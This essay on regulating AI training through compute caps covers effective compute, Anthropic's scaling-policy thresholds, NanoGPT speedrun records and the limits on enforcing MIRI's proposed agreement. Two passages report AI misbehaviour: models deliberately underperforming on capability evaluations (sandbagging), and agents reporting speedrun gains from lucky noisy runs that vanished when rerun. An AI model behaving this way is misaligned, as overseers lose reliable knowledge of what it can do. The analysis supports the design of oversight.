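Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies better than regulators, because a company has full access to its own models and knows how it trained them. Anthropic used effective compute for more than two years in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for testing and protecting its models.

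In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train the model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques, and gave loss on a test set as one way to track it.

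The company also wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still six times below the dangerous level in effective compute. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, the next test comes after effective compute has risen at most another fourfold, when the model should still be 1.5 times below the dangerous level. An error in A of more than 1.5 times between two tests could use up that whole margin.

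Anthropic struggled to establish the sixfold margin, according to an October 2024 review of the policy's first year that remains on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In one area of risk, staff had not designed the tests to establish the margin. Their techniques could not predict it with confidence, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. The company judged that this posed little risk at the time. It then dropped the sixfold figure, kept the fourfold one, and extended the interval from three months to six because teams had been rushing their tests.

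Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force from May 2025, called for a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met that description if it had either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second test because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those improvements. It planned to measure effective compute on a weighted basket of data on subjects such as coding and science, but called the method "an open research question" and said it might replace the measure.

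That version also contained something close to a cap. If a model needed stricter security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until that security was ready. Staff would compare the two models during the new one's pre-training and pause the run if it matched the earlier model.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the fourfold rule appears only in the record of past changes. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, but the policy doesn't define that phrase in FLOP.

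Effective compute still appears in a footnote about how fast AI is improving. As an example of normal progress, the footnote multiplies a threefold increase in compute by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup". Twice the normal rate would be about 81-fold over the same period. If that period is a year, the old rule would have required new tests about every seven and a half months at the normal rate and about every four months at the doubled rate. Reports due at fixed intervals do not become more frequent when progress speeds up, so Anthropic now depends on its staff to notice when a model is far enough ahead.

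Anthropic could stop using the measure fairly easily because nobody outside the company had planned around it. A legislature would find it harder to drop effective compute once it was written into a statute. A cap also needs a figure exact enough to decide whether a run is legal, while Anthropic needed only a rough signal for when to look more closely.

### Compute that training totals miss

Even if everyone agreed on algorithmic efficiency (A), training compute (C) would still be harder to define than it used to be. According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Epoch AI describes three problems with the totals that regulators use now. Some operations add far more to a model's abilities than others, developers use compute in ways that the totals leave out, and what a model can do when it is used depends on more than its training.

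Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program or another model can score, shows that some operations improve a model more than others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, at the start of this training and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, so it raised C by a factor of only 1.2. With a field-wide A, E rose by the same factor. A developer could pre-train a model to 8 × 10^24 effective FLOP, make a similar improvement through reinforcement learning, and finish at 9.6 × 10^24, just under a cap of 10^25.

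Lawmakers could give each kind of compute its own weight:

E = (A1 × C1) + (A2 × C2)

Here C1 is pre-training compute, C2 is reinforcement learning compute, and A1 and A2 are their weights. If A1 were 1 and A2 were 10, a run with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice its raw total. But Epoch AI's researchers think the gain from reinforcement learning may depend on how strong the pre-trained model is and on the model that scores its answers. If so, no fixed value of A2 would be right for every developer.

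The weight would matter more as reasoning training grew. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. It also found that reasoning training could soon use most of the total compute.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a difficult case for any count of training compute. Researchers at Epoch AI think that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. If they are right, a cap on raw compute set between the two would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. A field-wide A would not have changed this, because OpenAI released both models in 2025 and A would have been nearly the same for each. If GPT-5 used half as much compute, for example, its own A would have to be more than twice that of GPT-4.5 for its effective compute to be higher, and a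 regulator could have learned whether it was only by testing the models.

Distillation shows the difference between the two kinds of index even more clearly. Suppose a developer distills a model trained with 10^25 raw FLOP in 2026, using 3 × 10^23 raw FLOP. This is about the same fraction of the parent's compute that DistilBERT used, and suppose the copy also keeps as much of its parent's ability as DistilBERT did. If the field-wide A is 27 and the cap is 10^25 "2023 FLOP", the parent counts as 2.7 × 10^26, far above the cap. The copy counts as 8.1 × 10^24, so it is legal even though it can do nearly everything the parent can.

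A law could add the parent's compute to the copy's total. If it added all of the parent's compute, every small model distilled from a large one would count as a large run. If it divided that compute among the copies, a developer could lower each copy's total by making more of them. Distillation is common enough for this to matter. Meta, for example, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train its small and medium Llama 4 models.

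Synthetic data raises the same difficulty. For phi-4, a small language model, the compute used to generate synthetic data was about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI calls an extreme case. Counting that compute would change the total very little, and it would still leave out the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger model that generated the text. Kimi K2's developers went further and used models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. This compute doesn't fit neatly into the existing rules, which differ even on simpler cases. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order did not.

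The totals also omit reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, is even harder to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that developers could shift some of their spending from training to inference and get an equally capable system with less training compute. Users can also get better results by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Tools can improve results too. Epoch AI's examples include OpenAI's o3, which scores much higher with tools, and Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's models access to other software and makes them much better programmers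 with no further training.

Effective compute could reflect all of this if it were anchored to a benchmark, but a model would then have a different E for every inference budget, so the regulator would have to fix a budget for the test. Anthropic did so in 2023 for its tests of whether a model could act on its own, allowing about $1,000 per attempt at a task, roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. A legal test could use a similar figure. But $1,000 buys more computation every year, and a user willing to spend $100,000 could get more out of the model than the test showed.

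Regulators could also count inference compute directly, alongside training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* finds that this might better predict a model's abilities. However, it finds that the approach could be impractical because developers rarely publish the figures and researchers know less about how inference compute relates to ability.

### Hooker's criticism

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that she raises relevant problems, but reply that she overlooks what makes compute useful, misjudges what thresholds should do, and describes existing rules inaccurately. They defend a threshold only as an initial filter, and they expect algorithms to improve gradually enough for regulators to keep the threshold up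 to date.

Specialised models support her doubt about the proxy. When researchers set MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used a tiny amount of training compute compared with a leading language model. Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that for some subjects the right level may be too low to be practical. Effective compute doesn't solve this problem, because an A measured on language benchmarks doesn't apply to a model that designs molecules.

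California's governor made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds against such criticism. It argues that without a threshold, regulators would need expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous, and that many start-ups could not afford the tests, though large companies could. The article proposes using compute to select which models to test and allowing restrictions only on the basis of the test results.

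Part of that defence has weakened. Transformer relied on the leading language models consistently being those trained with the most compute, and GPT-5 appears to be an exception. The article had already seen some of this difficulty in OpenAI's o1. It suggested also counting compute for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it admitted was "a bit of a fudge".

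Both replies defend triggers, where a later test can correct a mistake. A cap allows no such test, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to caps.

Counting effective compute addresses her warning about obsolescence if people can agree on A. It can also make compute a better proxy for ability, but only if the regulator measures A for each model, which brings back the testing that Transformer argued small developers should be spared. Under a cap of 10^25 "2023 FLOP", a start-up that trains a model with 10^23 FLOP is well within the limit if the model's A is 20 but over it if A is 200.

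## Whether a cap can be adjusted without capability evaluations

Each remedy so far depends on an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Lawmakers need one to write a schedule, an agency needs one to reset a limit, and a cap counted in effective compute needs a published index of algorithmic progress. But lawmakers limit compute partly because they can't rely on tests of what models can do. If they need those tests to update the limit, a compute cap loses much of its advantage over a direct limit on capabilities.

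The argument that they do need them has three premises:

1. To offset efficiency gains, a regulator has to know how fast efficiency grows.
2. That rate is the yearly change in the compute needed to reach a fixed performance.
3. To measure performance, somebody has to evaluate models.

If all three premises hold, nobody can adjust a cap correctly without evaluations. Each is roughly true. But "evaluation" covers several kinds of work, from automated calculations to long sessions in which experts try to draw dangerous knowledge out of a model. A regulator also doesn't have to evaluate every model it regulates.

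### What a regulator has to know

A regulator needs the exact rate of algorithmic progress, g, only if it wants the cap to be exactly right. An upper bound on g is enough to keep the cap from becoming too loose. For example, lawmakers can take a rate from past studies, write a schedule based on it into law, and run no evaluations afterwards.

Past studies of algorithmic progress are themselves evaluations, because they compare models' losses or test scores. A fixed schedule for lowering the cap would therefore rely on evaluations done before the law takes effect, and nobody would find out later if the rate was wrong. Annual reports of training compute wouldn't reveal the error, because the figures would be the same whether a run at the cap matched the intended level or exceeded it a hundredfold. Lowering the cap at a cautious upper bound on the rate of progress, about 50-fold a year on present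 evidence, would soon forbid almost all training of language models.

A regulator can also correct a cap without forecasting g. Suppose the best models trained at the cap score 40 per cent on a test in the first year. Each year after that, the agency gives a test of the same difficulty to the best new models trained at the cap. If they still score 40, the cap is falling at the right speed. If they score 55, it is falling too slowly, so the agency works out how many times more compute than the original cap a developer would have needed to score 55 with first-day methods, and divides the current cap by that number.

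This method needs only a few models each year, but each correction comes after somebody has trained a model that is too capable. If the cap stays still between yearly tests and g is 6, the excess can reach sixfold before the agency reacts. If the cap also falls by a factor of 3 a year on a schedule, the excess can reach only twofold. The starting cap would need to be below any level the agency considers dangerous by at least that factor.

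Because g is defined as a change in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, measuring it requires measuring performance. However, g describes the methods available to a whole field, so a regulator can measure it on a sample of models, including models it trains itself. Developers would still only need to count their FLOP to know whether a training run was legal.

### Three kinds of evaluation

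Measuring loss is the simplest kind of evaluation, because nobody has to write questions, mark answers or decide what counts as dangerous. A program records the probability the model gives to each actual next token in unseen text. A loss of 3.28 means that the geometric average of these probabilities is about 3.8 per cent.

Scores on public benchmarks depend on more than a model's ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a score, and that evaluators can choose between competing tests of the same skill. Heim and Koessler give the examples of MATH, MGSM and GSM8K, which all measure mathematical ability.

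Tests for dangerous abilities are the hardest to run. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs expert knowledge and may have to handle secret information. Even then, the model may have an ability that the tester fails to draw out.

| Kind of evaluation | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The model and some unseen text | Predicts particular abilities poorly |
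| Public benchmark | Questions and a scoring rule | Developers can train for it |
| Dangerous abilities | Experts, time and close access | Can't prove that an ability is absent |

Most of the usual objections to evaluations, such as their cost, the lack of agreed methods and the need for expert judgement, apply far more to benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities than to measuring loss. So if loss is enough to measure g, somebody still has to evaluate models, but this causes little trouble.

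### Reference training runs

A public laboratory could measure g by training small models each year with the best new methods and recording how much compute they need to reach a set loss. Volunteers already do something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page, lists the rules as of February 2025. Contestants use eight H100s and have to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes when he reproduced the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Contestants may not change the training or test text, or use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds but take a long time to prepare. They may change anything else.

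Because chance affects every training run, contestants also have to submit enough runs to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

| Date | Record | Notable change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimiser |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster attention software |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches of data |
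| About October 2025 | 2.33 minutes | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Many small changes |

Backlist (2026), a site that collects social media posts, carried a claim in June 2026 that a group called Recursive had cut the time to 77.34 seconds, or 1.29 minutes.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Together they made training 31 times faster in 22 months, or about 6.5 times faster per year. But training became 15 times faster in the first eight months, a rate of about 60 times per year, and only about twice as fast between February 2025 and March 2026, a rate of about 1.9 times per year.

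Most of the early gains came from existing research. A METR researcher, helped by an AI model, classified each record by where its main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Because contestants applied years of other people's research to an old design within months, Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2 and gets a speedup of about 1.6 times a year.

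An agency that used the speedrun's records to adjust its cap in January 2025 would have cut it far too fast. A public laboratory could avoid this by starting from the best public methods of the base year and dating each later method by when it became available. It would also have to look beyond academic papers, because contestants had published many of the latest improvements only in the contest's code, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 forum post.

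### What the laboratory should count

The speedrun measures time, while a cap limits operations, and developers can save time without saving operations by keeping their chips busier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, another forum post, describes how much work goes into keeping chips busy as clusters grow, and how little of that work outsiders can see. A cap does not have to offset these gains, because a developer that uses its chips better still performs the same number of operations. Gundlach estimates that such savings made the speedrun only about 1.1 times faster, so time was a good substitute for FLOP there. The choice of measure matters more over longer periods. METR cites two estimates of the total improvement since GPT-2, one of 707-fold in training time on the same hardware and one of about 75-fold in cost. A laboratory measuring progress in order to adjust a cap should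 count FLOP.

It should also let the training data change. The speedrun's rules fix the data, which excludes an important source of efficiency. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion, with less than a third as many tokens as OpenAI had probably used. When Gundlach adds a rough allowance for better data, the rate rises from 1.6 to about 2.2 a year. He warns that part of the gain may come from text that suits HellaSwag especially well, and that OpenAI may have used its data wastefully.

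If contestants could choose their data, they could pick text that resembles the test text, which would lower the loss without making the model better in general. The laboratory would have to keep its test text secret and change it from time to time. It would also have to retrain old reference models whenever it changed the rules, as the speedrun's organisers did in 2025 when they banned a compiler setting and began timing some additional steps. Those changes made the existing record about four seconds slower.

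Random variation between runs can also look like progress. METR (2026) had AI agents, programs that work on a task without step-by-step instructions, try to improve the speedrun's code, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress by their own tally of best results, but when METR reran their final code, it was no faster than the starting point. The agents had picked the luckiest of many noisy runs. A laboratory that tried hundreds of methods would make the same mistake unless it repeated the winning runs before publishing a figure.

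### Small models and large ones

A speedrun uses less than 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10^24 cap. Some methods help only at particular sizes, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, thinks some of its tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. In October 2024 he scaled the contest's code at the time up to a model about 12 times larger. It matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's version. The same month's records had made the small model train about 3.5 times faster, so some of the gain was probably lost at the larger size. The Muon optimizer did transfer, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 models adopted it.

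Testing a method near the cap is the safest way to learn whether it works there. METR warns that developers of leading models may not be able to measure a pre-training method accurately until they have spent millions of dollars on compute. This is less of a problem under a low cap, because runs near it cost less. If each H100 runs at half its peak speed and costs $3.44 an hour, a price Gundlach gives for 2024, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.9 million and a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $19,000.

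In the base year, the laboratory could use the best public methods to train models with 10^18, 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and publish the loss of each. It would need to do this only once. In later years it would train models with newer methods and record how much compute they needed to reach those losses. If g were 3, matching the largest reference model a year later would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $640,000 at the same price. The real budget would be larger, because it may take several attempts to find the right settings for a new method, but it would still be much less than the leading companies spend on a single model.

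### Secret methods

A public laboratory can test only the methods it knows. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, and a cap would give them another, because every gain the laboratory discovers would lower the limit for everyone.

The harm depends on whether the laboratory falls further behind the companies. If public methods always trail secret ones by d years, companies can get g^d times more out of the cap than the laboratory's figures imply. For a delay of one year, this factor is 3 if g is 3 and 6 if g is 6. It stays the same from year to year, so lawmakers can cancel it by starting the cap lower. If companies become more secretive and the delay grows from one year to two, the factor grows from 3 to 9 if g is 3, and nobody outside the companies can see the change. Mertens and colleagues' 60-fold gap in efficiency between Microsoft and small developers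 would equal a delay of nearly four years if g is 3, though secret methods need not explain all of it.

The laboratory could search for unknown methods itself, with AI agents doing much of the work. The AI company Prime Intellect has tried this on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents performed about 10,000 runs in two weeks and reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. Humans had regained the lead on a later leaderboard, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with a record of 2,600 steps against 2,726 for the best of 18 AI models. The baseline was 3,290 steps.

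METR found a similar limit when it compared what agents and human researchers achieved for the same money. It estimated that agents gave better value only on budgets below a threshold, which depended on the model and was at most $3,000. A search by agents could therefore give only a minimum estimate of what a company might be hiding.

A law could require developers to register the methods they use for large runs and let inspectors read their training code. Reading the code would show which methods a developer uses, but it would seldom show how much compute they save. Heim and Koessler point out that architectures and training algorithms are hard to quantify and interact in complex ways, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed that separate gains can't simply be multiplied. Developers can also misread their own code. For months, the speedrun's software ignored a setting that contributors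 believed was working, until an AI agent called Station noticed.

An auditor has to run a method to measure how much compute it saves. Developers could hand their methods over in confidence, and the laboratory could add them to its reference runs and publish only the combined index. This would close most of the gap left by secret methods, but one institution would then hold every competitor's trade secrets, and a spy or a departing employee could take them all at once. Companies might also leave their best methods out of the register, so inspectors would have to compare the registered code with the code that ran on the companies' chips.

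Under MIRI's proposed agreement, monitors would check that approved runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect. They would have to recognise a new method but not measure its effect. Such an audit works only if the law also bans new methods.

### Prices and research spending

Economists often infer technical progress from prices, and falling training costs might seem to show how fast algorithms improve. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation for GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a better model for about $73, so the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

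Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which a cap doesn't need to offset. Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about 11 times more computation in 2024 than in 2019. If that accounts for the whole change in hardware, the rest of the fall is about 55-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year. But his estimate assumes the H100 is about twice as fast as the European Commission does. With the Commission's figure, hardware improved only 5.5-fold and the remaining rate is about a factor of 2 a year. If the true rate were 1.8, an agency that used the raw 2.5 for g would make the cap about five times too strict after five years.

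The calculation also relies on an evaluation. Karpathy counts a model as equal to GPT-2 if it matches GPT-2's CORE score, an average over 22 benchmarks. Mintlify's guide to nanochat, the software he used, gives the loss and CORE score of each reference run and recommends tracking total FLOP as well. nanochat is therefore another reference training run, measured by a benchmark instead of a loss. Without the score, we would know that the cost of training fell from $43,000 to $73, but not whether the cheaper model matched GPT-2.

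The prices companies charge for using a model are an even worse guide. They reflect competition, profit margins and the cost of running the model, and a company can cut its prices without improving its training.

Research spending has one real advantage as a measure, which is that companies spend the money before they get the results. An agency could collect figures on staff and experimental compute and estimate the efficiency gain they will produce. Economists do this with an elasticity, r, in the formula:

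A ∝ R^r

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is all the research effort so far. Tadepalli assumes that effort grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, but his range for r is so wide that g could be anywhere from 1.5 to 9. Researchers can narrow the range for r only by comparing past spending with past gains in performance, so this method also needs evaluations, though not of the models the agency is currently regulating.

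The relationship may also differ between projects. METR interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors and concluded that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400. At that rate, doubling the code's speed would take about 1,100 hours, and ten full-time researchers would make it about 250,000 times faster in a year, far beyond anything researchers have measured. The estimate may be reasonable for small changes by a few volunteers, but it does not hold for a company's research department.

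Spending figures also would not reflect changes in each researcher's productivity. METR cites self-reported estimates that AI made researchers about four times as productive at Anthropic and about twice as productive in its own survey, and advises great caution about both. If the true figure is anywhere near these, an agency that counts staff would underestimate g just as it begins to rise. Progress also does not follow spending smoothly. The speedrun record stayed near three minutes for about six months in 2025, then fell by 20 per cent in three months. An agency could treat a jump in research spending as a reason to measure again, but could not use it to calculate how far to lower the cap.

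### From loss to dangerous abilities

Reference runs that use loss avoid most of the trouble with evaluations, but a regulator cares about what a model can do. MIRI's staff call loss "meaningless" by itself, because someone has to connect it to a model's abilities. They mention that researchers can ask how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's, or check whether loss predicts benchmark scores. The second method requires a benchmark that matches some real ability, which is notoriously difficult to ensure.

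The connection also weakens when progress comes from outside pre-training. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the researchers who produced the standard estimate of g acknowledge that their method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune a model to perform. Comparing losses on web text would capture almost none of the gain that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in competition mathematics through reinforcement learning.

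Suppose the laboratory's loss index grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, as Gundlach's figures for the speedrun suggest, while the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 6 a year, the main estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues. After three years, a cap adjusted by the index would be about 50 times too high to hold benchmark scores at their original level.

Lawmakers could account for post-training with a fixed safety buffer. Heim and Koessler suggested a factor of about ten in 2024, before reasoning models became common. They reasoned that post-training can raise a model's abilities, but probably not by as much as several generations of larger models would. A fixed buffer covers the gains available when lawmakers choose it. If post-training improves every year, its gains will eventually exceed the buffer, and lawmakers will need capability evaluations to know when.

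The laboratory could track this kind of progress without testing every developer's models. It could apply the latest post-training methods to its own reference models and benchmark them, or test a few of the strongest legal models each year. The first approach costs more but doesn't depend on any company's cooperation.

### Worn-out tests and deliberate failure

Leading models may come close to the maximum score on a hard new benchmark in only about a year. After that, nobody can use the benchmark to tell how much compute a further improvement would have taken.

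This is a serious problem for a regulator that tracks the most advanced models, but less so for one that adjusts a cap. A cap is meant to hold legal models at a fixed level of capability. If it works, the best new models trained at the cap should score about the same every year, so a test on which they score 40 per cent should remain useful. If their scores climb towards the maximum, either the cap is too loose or developers have trained on the test questions.

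To tell those two explanations apart, the agency needs fresh questions and has to know whether they are as hard as the old ones. It could keep copies of several models from the base year and run them on every new version of the test. If the old models score 40 per cent on the old questions and 30 per cent on the new ones, the new version is harder, and the agency can adjust for that. The old models can't have been trained on the new questions, but new models may have been trained on similar ones, which would make progress look faster than it is and the cap stricter than it should be.

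Developers can sandbag by deliberately making their models underperform on capability evaluations. Algorithmic efficiency then appears to grow more slowly than it does, and the cap stays too high. Every developer under a cap would gain from sandbagging. Heim and Koessler add that a deceptive model might also underperform without its developer intending it.

Two things limit how much developers can distort the calculation by making their models score poorly. First, the agency is looking for the least compute that anyone needed to reach a given score, so it can use the best result and ignore poor ones. If several developers have the same method, one honest developer is enough to reveal it. But the developer with the most efficient secret method can still hide its lead, and its methods are the ones the agency most needs to know. Second, the laboratory can train its own models, which it has no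 commercial reason to make fail. A sufficiently deceptive model might still fail on purpose, so the laboratory would have to fine-tune the model on similar tasks to check whether it could do better.

Another method is to fix the compute and measure the result. Mintlify describes a 2026 contest, sponsored by OpenAI, in which entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a very small model, and the lowest loss won. An agency could run a similar contest with compute set at the cap and pay for good results. Companies might not enter their best methods, but independent researchers would have a reason to show what a legal run could achieve, and prizes would cost far less than inspecting every company.

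### Which adjustments need evaluations

| Adjustment | Evaluation needed once the cap is in force | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts on a schedule | None | Whether the rate is right |
| Emergency cut after a discovery or a jump in research spending | None | How large the cut should be |
| Cuts that follow better pre-training | Loss of the laboratory's own models | Secret methods, and gains from post-training |
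| Cuts that also follow post-training and distillation | Benchmarks on a sample of models | Abilities that the benchmarks don't cover |
| Raising the cap, or slowing its fall because society has adapted | Tests for dangerous abilities | Abilities that testers failed to draw out |

A government can lower a cap without testing any models. It can also measure improvements in pre-training without asking whether any model is dangerous or testing every model it regulates. But finding a mistake in the rate requires somebody to measure the performance of some models.

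A cap that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose, so an agency has the strongest reason to test for dangerous abilities before it raises a cap. It can run these tests on existing models above the cap, if the law has let those stay in use.

Without evaluations, an agency could keep lowering its cap but would have no good evidence for stopping. If it lowered the cap quickly to be safe, it would eventually ban harmless research and could not show critics which banned models were harmless. If it lowered the cap slowly, legal models could become more capable every year while the agency's compute records showed full compliance.

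## How a falling cap adds to the actors that must be watched

Each time a government lowers a cap on training compute, the cap becomes harder to enforce. Breaking it takes less money and fewer chips, so more people are able to do it.

### What it costs to reach the cap

MIRI's staff estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars and take 16 H100s 730 days. The time is based on each chip performing about 10^15 FLOP per second, half its peak speed for fast, low-precision arithmetic. The table shows what happens if the cap falls by a factor of 3 a year and chip prices stay the same.

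| Year | Cap (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the cap | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | $1,000,000 | 2 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | $333,000 | 8 months | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $111,000 | 81 days | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | $37,000 | 27 days | 14 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | $4,100 | 3 days | 48 days |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $460 | 8 hours | 5 days |

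Chips will probably get cheaper too. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a run at the cap costs about $14,000 in the third year and $790 in the fifth. Faster algorithmic progress has a larger effect. If g is 6, the same run costs about $4,600 in the third year even if chips get no cheaper.

MIRI's staff set the threshold for advance approval at 10^22 FLOP, partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users would not cross it by accident. Today someone with a single H100 would need almost four months to reach it. If the threshold fell along with the cap, the same person would reach it in about 11 hours by the fifth year.

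### Why the cluster limit has to fall too

The cluster limit is the number of chips one site may hold without being monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's agreement, which sets the limit at the computing power of 16 H100s. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners of 16 chips may use them unmonitored because a training run above the cap would take them two years, which is long enough to be impractical.

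A lower cap removes that protection unless the cluster limit falls at the same rate. With a g of 3, the limit drops from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, about 2 after two years, and one after two and a half years. The limit reaches one H100 in about 18 months with a g of 6, and in one year with a g of 16.

A government could settle for less protection and require only that an unmonitored run at the cap take at least 30 days. A limit of one H100 would meet that condition for 5.4 years if g is 3 and for 3.3 years if g is 6. After that, slower machines become a concern. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could reach the seventh-year cap in the table in about 53 days.

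Scher and colleagues also conclude that if efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous and watching data centres will no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### The lowest cap a government can enforce

The capacity to find small clusters puts a floor under the cap. A cluster of n chips, each performing s FLOP per second, can complete this much training in a time T:

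F = n × s × T

Let n be the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find, and T the time within which a government expects to learn of a run by other means, such as a whistleblower. Somebody could exceed a cap lower than F before anyone noticed. The table gives F when s is 10^15.

| Smallest cluster reliably found | T = 30 days | T = 1 year | T = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4.1 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
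| 100 H100s | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If inspectors can find only clusters of 1,000 or more chips, MIRI's starting cap is below the floor from the first day, even with a T of 30 days. At the same T and a g of 3, the cap stays above the floor for about 15 months if they can find clusters of 100, and for almost three years if they can find clusters of 16.

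MIRI's staff point out that 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips and a run of 10^24 FLOP, but they chose to give this difference little weight when they set their numbers.

Companies that declare their chips would still obey a cap below the floor, as would most people who follow the law. But MIRI's cap is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, and below the floor it would succeed only if nobody wanted to train one.

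The administrative work grows too. Under the draft agreement, countries have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, list it and move it to a declared facility, and they then update the list every 90 days. If the limit fell once a year, each cut would start another search for smaller sites with more owners. If countries again had 120 days, each search could take up a third of the year. The head of the agreement's technical body could immediately lower both the cap and the cluster limit, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, both agreed to keep it.

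Better chip security might lower the floor. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers would need two to five years to build tamper-resistant mechanisms into chips, which could let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. They suggest that fitting these mechanisms to existing chips might take another one to two years, and they know of no significant progress since the estimate. At a g of 3, the cap would fall by a factor of 27 to 2,200 over those three to seven years. The mechanisms also wouldn't cover the home computers that eventually matter, because they would be built only into specialised AI chips.

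### Whether 16 chips is already too strict

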